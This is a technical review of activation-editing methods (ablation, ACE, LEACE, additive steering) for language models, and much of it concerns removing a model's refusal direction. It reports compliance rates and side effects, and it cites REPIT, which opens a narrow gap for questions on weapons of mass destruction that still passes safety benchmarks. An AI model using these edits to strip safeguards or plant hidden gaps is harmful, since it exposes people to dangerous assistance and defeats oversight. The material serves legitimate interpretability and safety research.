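Because the edit comes after the last layer, Dang and Ngo could work out exactly why text collapses. Ablation at that point raises the scores of a fixed set of tokens and lowers those of others, in proportion to the size of the component it removes. Once this change exceeds the spread of the model's own scores, the same few tokens score highest at every step. For Gemma-2-9B under ablation, the average change on harmful prompts was 1.03 times the spread. In every other combination of model and method, the ratio was at most 0.90, and almost none of the text collapsed.

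Collapse is thus a matter of size, and a weaker edit should cure it without any change of zero point. Dang and Ngo tried this on Gemma-2-9B by removing only part of the component:

| Share of the component removed | Replies that collapsed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 125% | 83% |

The model complied with 21% of harmful requests after half the component was removed and 15% after all of it was removed, so the weaker edit also produced more of the target behaviour. These figures come from one model and one sample of the prompts used to calculate the direction. Still, they show that getting nonsense under ablation and fluent text under ACE does not prove that the zero point was at fault. The RWKV result follows this pattern, and a weaker ablation might have restored fluent text in that model as well.

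But weakening the ablation doesn't make it more selective. In Gemma-2-9B, ablation moves harmful requests about one and a half times as far as harmless ones, relative to the length of the activation. Halving the strength halves both movements, so the ratio stays the same. Moving the zero point to the harmless average changes the ratio, because the average harmless activation then stays where it is. By the displacement rule, this choice also gives the smallest average movement on harmless text. So when ordinary text is far from zero, reducing the strength can stop the collapse, but leaving ordinary text alone requires a better zero point.

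### A reference for which tokens?

In the two Llama models, ACE rewrote far more harmless answers than ablation did (73% against 46% in Llama-3.1-8B), although the effect described above should, by itself, have made it rewrite fewer. Part of the reason is that Dang and Ngo measured the reference mean at the last token of the prompt but applied the edit to every token of the reply. On generated tokens, this reference was off by about 0.2 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on the same scale as the class averages above. When they measured it on generated tokens, the ratio of the push on harmful requests to the push on harmless text rose from 3.2 to 14.8 in the Llama model and from 1.6 to 3.4 in the Gemma model. They calculated these ratios from activations and did not rerun the full test on new replies.

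Marshall and colleagues also computed their averages at the last prompt token but edited all tokens. The same mismatch may affect their results, though nobody has measured it at their layers. The "concept-absent" level seems to vary with position in the text, so a single reference mean is an approximation.

Dang and Ngo prefer to change the direction. They subtract its projection onto the average harmless activation and rescale what remains to length 1. The harmless average then has almost no component along the new direction, so plain ablation and ACE at strength 0 become nearly the same edit. This cut the share of rewritten answers to 34% in Llama-3.1-8B, 26% in Llama-3.2-3B and 33% in Gemma-2-9B. It also weakened the edit somewhat. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 57% of harmful requests, compared with 69% under ACE.

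Editing can change an answer without making it worse. When another model compared the edited answers with the originals, it did not strongly favor either in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and method. The exception was ACE on Gemma-2-9B, where the edited answers lost 28% of the comparisons and won 4.5%. Scores on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU changed by at most 0.7 points throughout, so they would not have revealed this problem.

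### Results at other layers

Comparisons at the middle layers, where most researchers steer, usually change more than the zero point. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method for choosing directions automatically, compares ablation at every layer with ACE at one layer in six models. ACE suppressed refusal more in Llama-3.1-8B (84% compliance against 63%) and in two Gemma models. Ablation did better in Llama-3.1-70B (83% against 78%), Qwen2.5-7B (90% against 81%) and Qwen2.5-72B (89% against 57%). In these runs, an added instruction made the model refuse all the prompts used to select the direction, but this changed compliance by no more than two points. Siu and colleagues suggest that some models represent refusal linearly and others affinely, but the number of edited layers could equally explain some of the difference.

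In *SteeringSafety* too, ablation acted on every layer and ACE on only one, which complicates the comparison. The paper scores each method by dividing the improvement in the target behaviour by the typical change in other behaviours, so a higher score is better. For suppressing refusal, ACE scored 7.9 on Llama-3.1-8B and 9.7 on Qwen2.5-7B, while ablation scored 6.7 and 4.6. For reducing social bias, ablation scored higher than ACE on all three models tested, with 6.9 against 2.2 on Qwen2.5-7B. Even with the difference in layers, this reversal is a reason not to generalise from refusal alone.

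The effect of ACE is also less predictable at strengths outside the range its derivation covers. Siu and colleagues used it to restore refusal in models that had largely lost it. A strength of 1 reduced compliance with harmful requests by 10–20%, with little extra refusal of harmless ones. Strengths of 2 and 3 gave inconsistent results, and in Gemma-2-9B they raised compliance above its starting level. Siu and colleagues read this as evidence against both a linear and an affine account of refusal. A narrower conclusion is safer, because the two conditions specify what ACE should do only at strengths 0 and 1, and a strength of 3 takes the component far beyond the average of the examples that show the behaviour.

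Later work has also adopted ACE to limit side effects, without testing it against ablation. *REPIT* (Siu, Henry and colleagues, 2025) altered a refusal direction so that it would affect only one category of harmful request, questions about weapons of mass destruction, and used ACE to keep activations close to their baseline on harmless text. Across five open models, compliance rose to between 40% and 70% in that category and stayed near 10% in the other harmful categories. The unaltered difference-in-means direction had raised compliance in those other categories too.

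They had selected the altered direction to keep compliance in the other categories below 10% on validation prompts, so the low compliance there is partly a result of the selection. Compliance also stayed near 10% on four safety benchmarks that played no part in the selection, which is better evidence. They present this as a warning that a model can pass standard safety tests and still have a narrow, deliberate gap. The experiment is weak evidence about ACE, because the main comparison is between two vectors, and ablation with the altered vector might have been just as selective.

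## Can an affine edit remove a concept with the least possible change?

Ablation, clamping and ACE each start from a formula, and their side effects are worked out afterwards. Another approach is to state what the edit must achieve, then solve for the smallest change that achieves it. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) does this for erasing a concept, and *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) does it for moving activations from one class to another. Both measure change by mean squared displacement.

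### What LEACE guarantees

A linear predictor takes a sum of an activation's entries, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and adds a constant. LEACE edits activations so that no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess about whether the concept is present. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when activations with the concept and activations without it have the same mean.

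One half of the proof assumes that the two class means are equal and that the predictor is scored by a convex loss, such as cross-entropy. With such a loss, replacing the predictor's outputs within each class with their average never increases the expected loss. A linear predictor's average output on a class is its output at the class mean, so when the means are equal, this replacement gives every example the same output. Some constant guess therefore does at least as well as the predictor.

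The restriction to convex losses matters because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a linear score can still rank examples by class when the class means are equal. Suppose three formal sentences score −1, −1 and 2, and three informal ones all score 0. Both averages are 0, but calling every negative score "formal" and the rest "informal" gets five of the six right.

Directional ablation along the difference in means provides the same guarantee, because it removes the only line along which the two class means differ. ACE at any fixed strength does too. LEACE's advantage is that it provides the guarantee with a smaller change.

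### The map

LEACE uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each entry of the activations varies and how the entries vary together. With $\mu$ as the mean of all activations, the map is

$$v' = v - W^{+} P\, W (v - \mu)$$

The matrix $W$, the pseudo-inverse of $\Sigma^{1/2}$, whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ projects onto the directions that separate the classes in this rescaled space, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For two classes and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

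$$v' = v - \frac{r^\top \Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)}{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r}\; r$$

So LEACE, like ablation, moves activations along the difference in means, $r$, but the two differ in how far they move each one. In ablation, the distance depends on the activation's component along $u$, while LEACE calculates it using $\Sigma^{-1}r$, which corrects for variation unrelated to the concept.

The mean squared displacement of LEACE is $1/(u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u)$. For clamping the component to its mean, it is $u^\top\Sigma u$, the variance $s^2$ in the displacement rule, which is never smaller. The two are equal only if the component along $u$ is uncorrelated with everything at right angles to $u$. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that ablation is identical to LEACE when activations average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. Dang and Ngo's measurements suggest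 that activations in many models do not average zero.

### Why the projection is oblique

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with activations that have two entries. The first entry is 1 or −1 and has nothing to do with the concept. The second is the first entry plus 1 if the concept is present, or minus 1 if it is absent. Four equally common activations result:

| Activation | Concept | After ablation | After LEACE |
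|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | present | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | absent | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | present | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | absent | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the difference in means points straight up. Ablation sets the second entry to zero, which moves two of the activations by 2 and leaves the others in place, so the mean squared displacement is 2. LEACE sets the second entry equal to the first, which moves every activation by 1, so the mean squared displacement is 1.

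Ablation removes everything in the second entry, including the part that came from the first. But the first entry is still there, so LEACE can use it to compute what the second would have been without the concept and restore that value.

On graph paper, ablation is an orthogonal projection because it moves each point perpendicularly onto the horizontal axis. LEACE moves each point vertically onto the diagonal, and this projection is oblique because the movement is not perpendicular to the diagonal. An orthogonal projection finds the nearest point on a given line, but erasing the concept only requires removing the vertical difference between the class means, so we can choose the line.

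Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique one like LEACE's can lengthen the vector it acts on, as when (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, activations in some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever the edit would have increased the total variance.

Gaintseva and colleagues extend the method to swapping a concept for its opposite. The standard method subtracts the projection twice, which turns (1, 2) into (1, −2), a point far from all four activations. Their map, LEACE-Switch, doubles the LEACE displacement and turns (1, 2) into (1, 0), the activation with the same first entry and the opposite concept. They report that LEACE-Switch switches concepts more reliably than the standard method in language models and image generators.

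### The damage to language modelling

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE by erasing part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every transformer block in seven models. They compared it with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection, and with erasing the same number of random directions. The table shows the loss in bits per byte on ordinary text for four of the models.

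| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to LEACE disturbing other features less, but SAL also lacks a constant term, so the methods differ in both their zero point and their angle of projection. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Even LEACE was very destructive here. Predicting tokens from their overall frequency alone would give 2.66 for the Pythia models, which is better than the edited 12B model's result. But part of speech is a hard test, since a model can hardly write grammatical text without it.

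### Moving one class onto another

Erasing a concept is different from steering away from it. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that can no longer tell toxic text from non-toxic text, which might well produce more toxic text. To prevent toxic output, we want to move toxic activations to where non-toxic ones lie and leave the non-toxic ones alone.

Suppose we want to move informal sentences onto formal ones and require only that the class means match afterwards. Singh and colleagues prove that the affine edit with the least mean squared displacement is

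$$v' = v + (\mu_1 - \mu_0) \quad \text{for informal sentences only}$$

This edit adds the difference in means. The average informal sentence has to move by exactly $r$, and, as with raising the formality of ordinary text, the smallest change that achieves this moves every sentence by the same amount. The argument doesn't assume that the edit is affine, so a nonlinear edit could not make a smaller change.

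Ordinary additive steering differs from this edit because it changes every activation, which preserves the gap between the class means. The theorem therefore supports addition at full strength, combined with a way to detect which activations to edit. Singh and colleagues used a small neural network to detect gender, and for toxicity they checked which class mean was closer to the activation.

They also derive a map for when the covariances must match too:

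$$v' = \mu_1 + A(v - \mu_0), \qquad A = \Sigma_0^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\,\Sigma_1\,\Sigma_0^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_0^{-1/2}$$

Here $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. If $A$ has a single entry, it is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose informal sentences average 1.4 with a standard deviation of 1, and formal ones average 6.4 with a standard deviation of 2. An informal sentence at 2.4 then moves to 8.4, one standard deviation above the formal average, whereas addition would move it to 7.4. When the covariances are equal, $A$ is the identity matrix and the map reduces to addition. *One Vector or Many* (2026) makes the same point using optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least change. Adding the difference in means is the optimal map between two Gaussian distributions with equal covariances.

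### Bias and toxicity

Singh and colleagues first tested these edits on short biographies, using a classifier to predict which of 28 professions each person had. The table shows the typical difference in how often the classifier was right about men and women in the same profession, so lower is better.

| Model | Unedited | LEACE | Addition | Mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
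| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

LEACE and addition performed about equally, as one might expect, since both equalise the means. Matching the covariances helped more, and reduced accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

Singh and colleagues trained the classifier after making the edit, which makes the test harder. In a similar experiment on BERT, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

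An edit can also remove information that the task needs. Singh and colleagues classified the sentiment of tweets in two dialects. In the most skewed version of their data, 95% of the tweets in one dialect were positive. Addition cut the gap between dialects from 0.193 to 0.069, but accuracy fell from 91% to 65%, according to their appendix (the main text gives somewhat different accuracies). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that addresses this problem by preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label.

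For text generation, Singh and colleagues edited the last hidden state of GPT-2 Large at each step. They ran each edit twice, once on only the activations closer to the toxic mean and once on all activations.

| Edit | Applied to | Mean of highest toxicity scores | Share toxic | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 25% | 22.6 |
| Addition | closer to toxic | 0.33 | 16% | 22.7 |
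| Addition | all | 0.28 | 11% | 23.7 |
| Mean and covariance | closer to toxic | 0.29 | 9% | 24.2 |
| Mean and covariance | all | 0.17 | 3% | 54.0 |

The covariance map beats addition when both are selective. But addition applied to everything does about as well as the selective covariance map, with slightly less damage to ordinary text, so part of the covariance map's advantage may come from a stronger edit. Applying the covariance map to everything more than doubles perplexity, which is unsurprising because the formula for $A$ assumes activations from the toxic class.

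*SAKE* (2025), which steers activations to change facts a model recalls, also compared a covariance-matching map with adding the difference in means. The map scored higher on all three measures in both models. On one measure in Llama 2 7B, the map scored 44 and adding the difference in means scored 21, but the other five gains were between 1 and 7 points.

### Pushing the right way when the labels are wrong

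A second argument for the difference in means, besides least change, is EleutherAI's proof that it is the safest choice when our labels may not match the model's own concept. Suppose the model detects that concept with an unknown linear predictor, $\eta(v) = \beta^\top v + c$. The proof assumes only that this predictor does better on our labels than any constant prediction, under a convex loss that favors higher outputs on examples with the concept and lower outputs on the rest.

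It follows that $\beta^\top r > 0$. Otherwise, the predictor's average output would be no higher on concept-present examples than on concept-absent ones. Replacing each class's outputs with their average would not increase the loss, and neither would then replacing both averages with the overall average. The result is a constant predictor, so the original could not have been better than a constant guess.

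Pushing an activation one unit along $u$ changes the predictor's output by $u^\top\beta$, which is therefore always positive. No other direction guarantees an increase. For example, if $r = (3, 4)$, the unknown weights could be $\beta = (-1, 1)$, since $\beta^\top r = 1$. A one-unit push along $(1, 0)$ then lowers the output by 1, even though formal sentences have a larger first entry on average. A one-unit push along $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ raises it by 0.2.

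That 0.2 is small, and the proof allows it to be even smaller. If we knew $\beta$, moving one unit along it would raise the output by 1.41. The difference in means is therefore a safe choice when $\beta$ is unknown, but not necessarily an efficient one. The argument doesn't apply if the model's concept is not linear.

### Why LEACE may not help with refusal

LEACE is optimal by its own criterion, but it often made control of refusal worse in preliminary trials by Marshall and colleagues, who give no figures for them. They suggest that linear methods may be unable to erase refusal fully, but other explanations are at least as plausible.

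LEACE is designed only to equalise the class averages, whereas ACE gives every activation the same component in order to standardise control. In the four-point example, LEACE leaves two activations with a component of 1 and two with −1. It also preserves the overall mean, so a map fitted on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would move both class averages to the midpoint between them rather than to the harmless average.

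LEACE also needs far more data than the difference in means does. For activations with 4,096 entries, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct values. Belrose and colleagues fitted their maps on about four million tokens, but refusal directions usually come from a few hundred prompts. With fewer examples than dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The pseudo-inverse can then separate the training prompts perfectly using accidental differences between them, and the distance it gives for a new prompt may be mostly noise. Either this or LEACE's tendency to lengthen activations could explain why it did harm.

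Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether correcting for covariance helps additive steering. They varied the direction gradually from a covariance-adjusted one to the plain difference in means and compared the steering effects at the same KL divergence on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best direction for steering was always closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detecting the concept was. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference in means, but this gain shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts for detection and steering. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes steering a model's output language, also found that a covariance-adjusted direction steered only weakly at any layer or strength.

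These results are evidence against moving activations along a covariance-adjusted direction, but LEACE moves them along $r$ and uses the adjusted vector $\Sigma^{-1}r$ only to set how far each one moves. If anything, this method fits what Sadeghi and Becker found, provided there is enough data to estimate $\Sigma$.

The least change to activations may also not be the least change to the output. For a small displacement $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new next-token distributions is approximately

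$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$$

where $G$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the distribution is to movement in each direction. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) checked this approximation in 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and for small edits the median ratio of predicted to measured change was 1.000. *FishBack* (2026) and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) both use $G$ in place of ordinary length when designing edits.

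Weighting by a fixed $G$ would not change LEACE's edit, because Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE has the smallest mean squared displacement under every fixed weighting of directions at once. The objection therefore applies only if the sensitive directions differ between contexts, as they did in the four models described earlier, or if the edit is too large for the approximation. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* notes that the approximation is only local and does not bound the true divergence. It may well not hold for an edit strong enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

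Finally, refusal may not be linear, or may need more than one direction. For a concept that is either present or absent, LEACE removes a single dimension, and later layers could recover the concept from what remains. The biographies give some evidence of this. After mean matching, a biography's nearest neighbours still shared its gender more often than after covariance matching, which reduced the rate to about chance. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* treats a single refusal direction as a special case of a space with several. However, ablation and ACE also remove only one dimension, so this can explain why LEACE brought no improvement, but not why it did worse. Fitting LEACE on more and more prompts would be a more informative test, because an error from estimating the covariance should shrink as the sample grows.

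## Does ablation disturb ordinary text less than addition?

Ablation disturbed ordinary text less than addition in 13 chat models from 2024 and earlier. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal in each model by ablating the refusal direction and, separately, by subtracting the full difference in means, which is additive steering with a negative sign. The two edits suppressed refusal about equally well, but subtraction raised the loss on the models' own harmless text about 13 times as much as ablation did. Some of that gap probably comes from how they chose the direction and the strength, and results for other behaviours are less consistent.

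### Loss on three kinds of text

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss on web text from the Pile, on the ready-made answers in Alpaca, and on answers that each unedited model had written to 100 Alpaca instructions. They added the third set because some chat models predict unfamiliar text badly even without an edit. For example, Gemma 7B's loss on the Pile was 5.98, while most other models had losses close to 2.

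The averages below are calculated from their results for the individual models.

| Text | Unedited loss | Change under ablation | Change under subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.56 | +0.004 | +0.160 |
| Alpaca | 1.83 | +0.010 | +0.093 |
| The model's own answers | 0.19 | +0.023 | +0.313 |

The unedited models gave the tokens in their own answers a geometric mean probability of 0.83. Ablation reduced this to 0.81 and subtraction to 0.61. In every model, subtraction raised the loss (the negative log of this probability) at least six times as much as ablation did.

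The pattern is the same on the Pile, with smaller numbers. Subtraction raised the loss in all 13 models, whereas ablation lowered it slightly in six and never raised it by more than 0.03.

Alpaca is the exception. In four models (Llama 2 7B and 70B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B), the loss was lower under subtraction than under ablation. The full results for Llama 3 8B, which include a version fine-tuned on harmful examples, suggest a reason:

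| Edit | Refused | Judged safe | The Pile | Alpaca | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% | 2.348 | 1.912 | 0.195 |
| Ablation | 1% | 15% | 2.362 | 1.944 | 0.213 |
| Subtraction | 1% | 16% | 2.469 | 1.912 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 8% | 2.382 | 1.626 | 0.273 |

The first two columns cover replies to 100 harmful requests. Fine-tuning cut the loss on Alpaca sharply while raising it on the other two sets. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the answers in their fine-tuning data happened to resemble Alpaca's. If so, the loss on Alpaca partly measures how closely a model's style matches answers it didn't write, and subtraction may have accidentally shifted the four Llama models towards that style.

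The models' own answers have the opposite problem. Each model wrote its answers by taking the most likely token at every step, so almost any edit will raise the loss, including one that leaves the answers just as good. If the models had instead sampled tokens from their predicted distribution $P$, the average rise in loss after an edit that changes $P$ to $Q$ would be exactly the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[-\log Q(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[-\log P(x)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

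The largest gap in the first table is therefore evidence that subtraction changes the model more, but the smaller gap on the Pile is better evidence that subtraction makes the model worse.

### Why subtraction overshoots

Arditi and colleagues explain the difference with a plot of activations from Gemma 7B. Subtraction moves harmful requests to where harmless ones normally lie, as intended. But it moves harmless requests by the same amount, to a region where neither kind normally lies.

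Suppose harmless requests have an average component of 1 along the refusal direction and harmful ones have an average of 6. Subtracting the difference of 5 from both lowers the harmful average to 1 and the harmless average to −4. Ablation sets both averages to 0, so it shifts the harmless average by 1 instead of 5.

The displacement rule implies that this explanation holds only if harmless text lies near zero, which isn't true of every model. Based on Dang and Ngo's last-layer measurements, ablation moves the average harmless request less than half as far as subtraction would in Llama-3.2-3B, but almost twice as far in Gemma-2-9B. They did not test subtraction, so the claim that it would disturb harmless text less than ablation in Gemma-2-9B is still a prediction.

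### How much of the gap comes from the set-up?

Arditi and colleagues selected their directions in a way that favoured ablation. They computed many candidates for each model and discarded any whose ablation changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. For the 13 directions they kept, the KL divergence under ablation was between 0.014 and 0.092. They applied no such filter to subtraction. The low loss after ablation is therefore partly a result of the selection. The filter also probably favours directions along which harmless text lies near zero, so that ablation changes it little.

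The effect of subtraction also depends on its strength, and Arditi and colleagues report only one strength, the full difference in means. Llama 3 8B refused just 1% of harmful requests at that strength, so a weaker subtraction might have worked nearly as well and done less damage. For small edits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, so halving the strength would cut the average rise on the models' own answers from 0.31 to about 0.08. Matching ablation's 0.023 would require about a quarter of the original strength, which may be too weak to suppress refusal. This estimate is crude because these edits may be too large for the approximation, but it suggests that tuning would narrow the gap and might not close it.

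Work on additive steering alone confirms that the choice of settings matters a lot. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) limited how much an edit could reduce capability. With a 1% limit, 37.5% of the nonzero settings met both the behavioural and capability requirements. With a 3% limit, 72.7% did, and raising the limit to 5% added little.

Ablation was probably at a disadvantage in this comparison, because it acted at every layer while subtraction acted at only one. Ablating at every layer makes sense, since later layers can otherwise write the component back into the residual stream. Ablation still disturbed the text less, so the difference in layers is no reason to discount the result.

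*SteeringSafety* provides a fairer test because it applied the same KL limit to every method. Ablation still had the advantage in suppressing refusal. Its ratio of effect to side effects was 6.7 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, while the ratios for three additive methods were between −0.3 and 0.9. However, the search tried only whole-number strengths for the additive methods, so it did not test subtracting the direction at half strength.

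### Benchmarks after ablation

Arditi and colleagues also ran six benchmarks on all 13 models before and after building the ablation into the weights, which has the same effect as ablating while the model runs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with averages calculated from their scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
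| ARC | school science | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic problems | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 |
| WinoGrande | resolving ambiguous pronouns | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 |
| TinyHellaSwag | choosing plausible endings | 0.0 | −2.5 to +3.2 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 |

Apart from TruthfulQA, most of the changes were within the noise. The exceptions were Qwen 7B, whose scores fell significantly on MMLU (from 56.8 to 54.8) and GSM8K (from 48.1 to 41.8), and Yi 34B, whose scores fell on MMLU and WinoGrande. These two models were also among the three whose loss on their own answers rose most under ablation, so the two measures roughly match on which models ablation harmed most.

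These scores support the claim that ablation does little damage to capabilities, but Arditi and colleagues give no benchmark scores for subtraction, so the results don't show whether ablation does less damage than subtraction.

Benchmarks can also miss changes that a user would notice. Dang and Ngo point out that a multiple-choice answer depends only on which of four letters scores highest. Arditi and colleagues compared the answers that edited and unedited versions of Llama 3 8B wrote to a random sample of harmless instructions, and found them essentially indistinguishable and often identical. Dang and Ngo got a much worse result at the last layer, where ablation rewrote between 30% and 88% of harmless answers.

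### Is the fall on TruthfulQA off-target?

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, and within each family the fall was smaller in larger models. Arditi and colleagues note that the benchmark includes categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the kinds of request that models refuse. In one question, the user asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unedited Llama 3 8B rejected the premise. The edited model said there was no definitive proof, but suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth.

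If the aim was only to stop the model refusing harmful requests, the fall in its TruthfulQA score is an off-target effect, but ablation may not be at fault. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the direction represents. If it represents something broader than refusal, such as a readiness to object to what the user has said, removing it should also make the model less likely to correct a false premise. They add that fine-tuning away a model's safeguards also lowers TruthfulQA scores. Any method that removes refusal might lower them, so the fall is weak evidence about which form to use.

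*SteeringSafety* found that suppressing refusal had side effects well beyond TruthfulQA. The most consistent were on social behaviours, including sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user) and attempts to prolong the conversation. Other effects depended on the model. For example, judgments about everyday morality became much worse in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in Qwen2.5-7B. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% whichever behaviour was steered. The increase in sycophancy fits the idea that the refusal direction also encodes a readiness to object, but the result covers several methods, none of which rules out other explanations.

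### What each form can test

Ablation can only remove a component that is already there. If a harmless request's activations have almost no component along the refusal direction, ablating that direction barely changes them, and the model answers as usual. To make the model refuse, we have to add the direction or clamp the component to a high value.

Addition can therefore test whether a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, and ablation can test whether it is necessary. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post that previewed the refusal paper, predicts that if one feature controls refusal, erasing it will block refusal and injecting it will cause refusal.

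The post's test of the second prediction was a clamp, because it set each harmless prompt's component to the average for harmful prompts. The later paper added the difference in means instead. Both made models refuse harmless requests, so the result doesn't depend on the choice between adding and clamping.

The preview is also a cleaner test of sufficiency than the paper because its directions were chosen only for how well ablating them blocked refusal, so adding them was not guaranteed to cause it. For the paper, Arditi and colleagues also required that adding the direction cause refusal on a small validation set. Llama 3 70B narrowly met this requirement, with roughly even odds of opening its reply with a refusal when the direction was added.

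Subtraction can also suppress a behaviour, but this is weaker evidence than ablation provides that the behaviour needs the direction. Pushing a component far below its usual range may introduce a new signal that later layers respond to, such as a strong cue to comply. Ablation has a similar weakness when zero is an unusual value for that component.

Dang and Ngo also ran ablation in reverse. A strength of −1 doubles the existing component, which can make a model more likely to refuse but also amplifies the zero-point problem. In Gemma-2-9B, 31% of the output collapsed into repetition at a strength of −1, and at least 95% did at −1.5. With their corrected direction, which has almost no overlap with the average harmless activation, the text stayed fluent down to −2. Defending against jailbreaks this way still made the model refuse more harmless requests.

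### Controls for a test of necessity

If a behaviour disappears after ablation, the behaviour may depend on the direction, or the edit may have disrupted the model. Ablating a random direction helps to distinguish these explanations. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applied this control to replies that it classes as derailed. It estimated a direction from half of the 100 test items, ablated that direction at all 80 layers and tested the model on the other half, then swapped the halves.

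Ablating the fitted direction reduced the number of derailed replies from 21 of 50 to 9 in the first half, and from 23 to 5 in the second. Ablating a random direction left the behaviour intact, which is good evidence that the fitted direction matters. The fitted direction can't be the only cause, though, because some replies still derailed after it was ablated.

The random ablation changed the wording of 42 of 50 replies in one half and 44 in the other. So a high rate of changed replies doesn't mean that an edit has affected something important, because ablating an arbitrary direction at every layer may be enough to produce it.

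*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows that ablation is not always gentle. The experiments impaired a model's language in 54 ways and identified a direction for each impairment. Removing these directions undid impairments, but the paper rejects the inference that the impairments worked through them, because removing the same directions from the intact model changed all 54 of its answers, and 20 of those failed a fluency check.

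### One direction or several

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* uses both tests to measure how many directions are needed to control a behaviour. It defines a behaviour as $t$-dimensionally steerable if control by both addition and ablation improves as the number of directions rises to $t$, and then levels off. Control is the share of replies that show the intended change and are still coherent. The study tested sets of 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

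One direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests in both models. Adding it caused refusal and removing it suppressed refusal, while using more directions helped little. Several ways of constructing the direction worked about equally well, so this result doesn't imply a unique refusal direction.

By contrast, even five directions did not reliably control general refusal, in which the model was instructed to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fission and fusion. In Llama, the effect of addition levelled off at about three directions by one method, but ablation barely reduced refusal. In Qwen, ablation did alter refusal but made many replies incoherent. Removing the directions for safety refusal had little effect on general refusal in either model.

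The Llama result shows why both tests are necessary. Adding a set of directions can be enough to produce a behaviour even when the model has other ways to produce it, and ablating those directions leaves the other ways intact. However, the study tuned the layer and strength only for addition and ablated a fixed range of middle layers, so some of the difference may come from the tuning.

The incoherence in Qwen appeared when the study ablated three or five directions, for both kinds of refusal. Displacement offers a partial explanation. If the directions are at right angles and an activation has components $p_1, \dots, p_k$ along them, removing all of them moves it by a squared distance of

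$$\|v' - v\|^2 = p_1^2 + \dots + p_k^2$$

Each additional direction can only increase this distance and may remove something other behaviour depends on. The study covers only refusal in two fairly small models, with 50 prompts in each test, so it can't show how many directions other behaviours need.

### Behaviours other than refusal

Ablation can be selective when the target is something other than refusal. In *LangFIR* (2026), ablating two features specific to one language at a given layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised cross-entropy loss mainly on text in that language. This held for Polish, Chinese, Portuguese and German, though the effect in late layers was weaker for Chinese.

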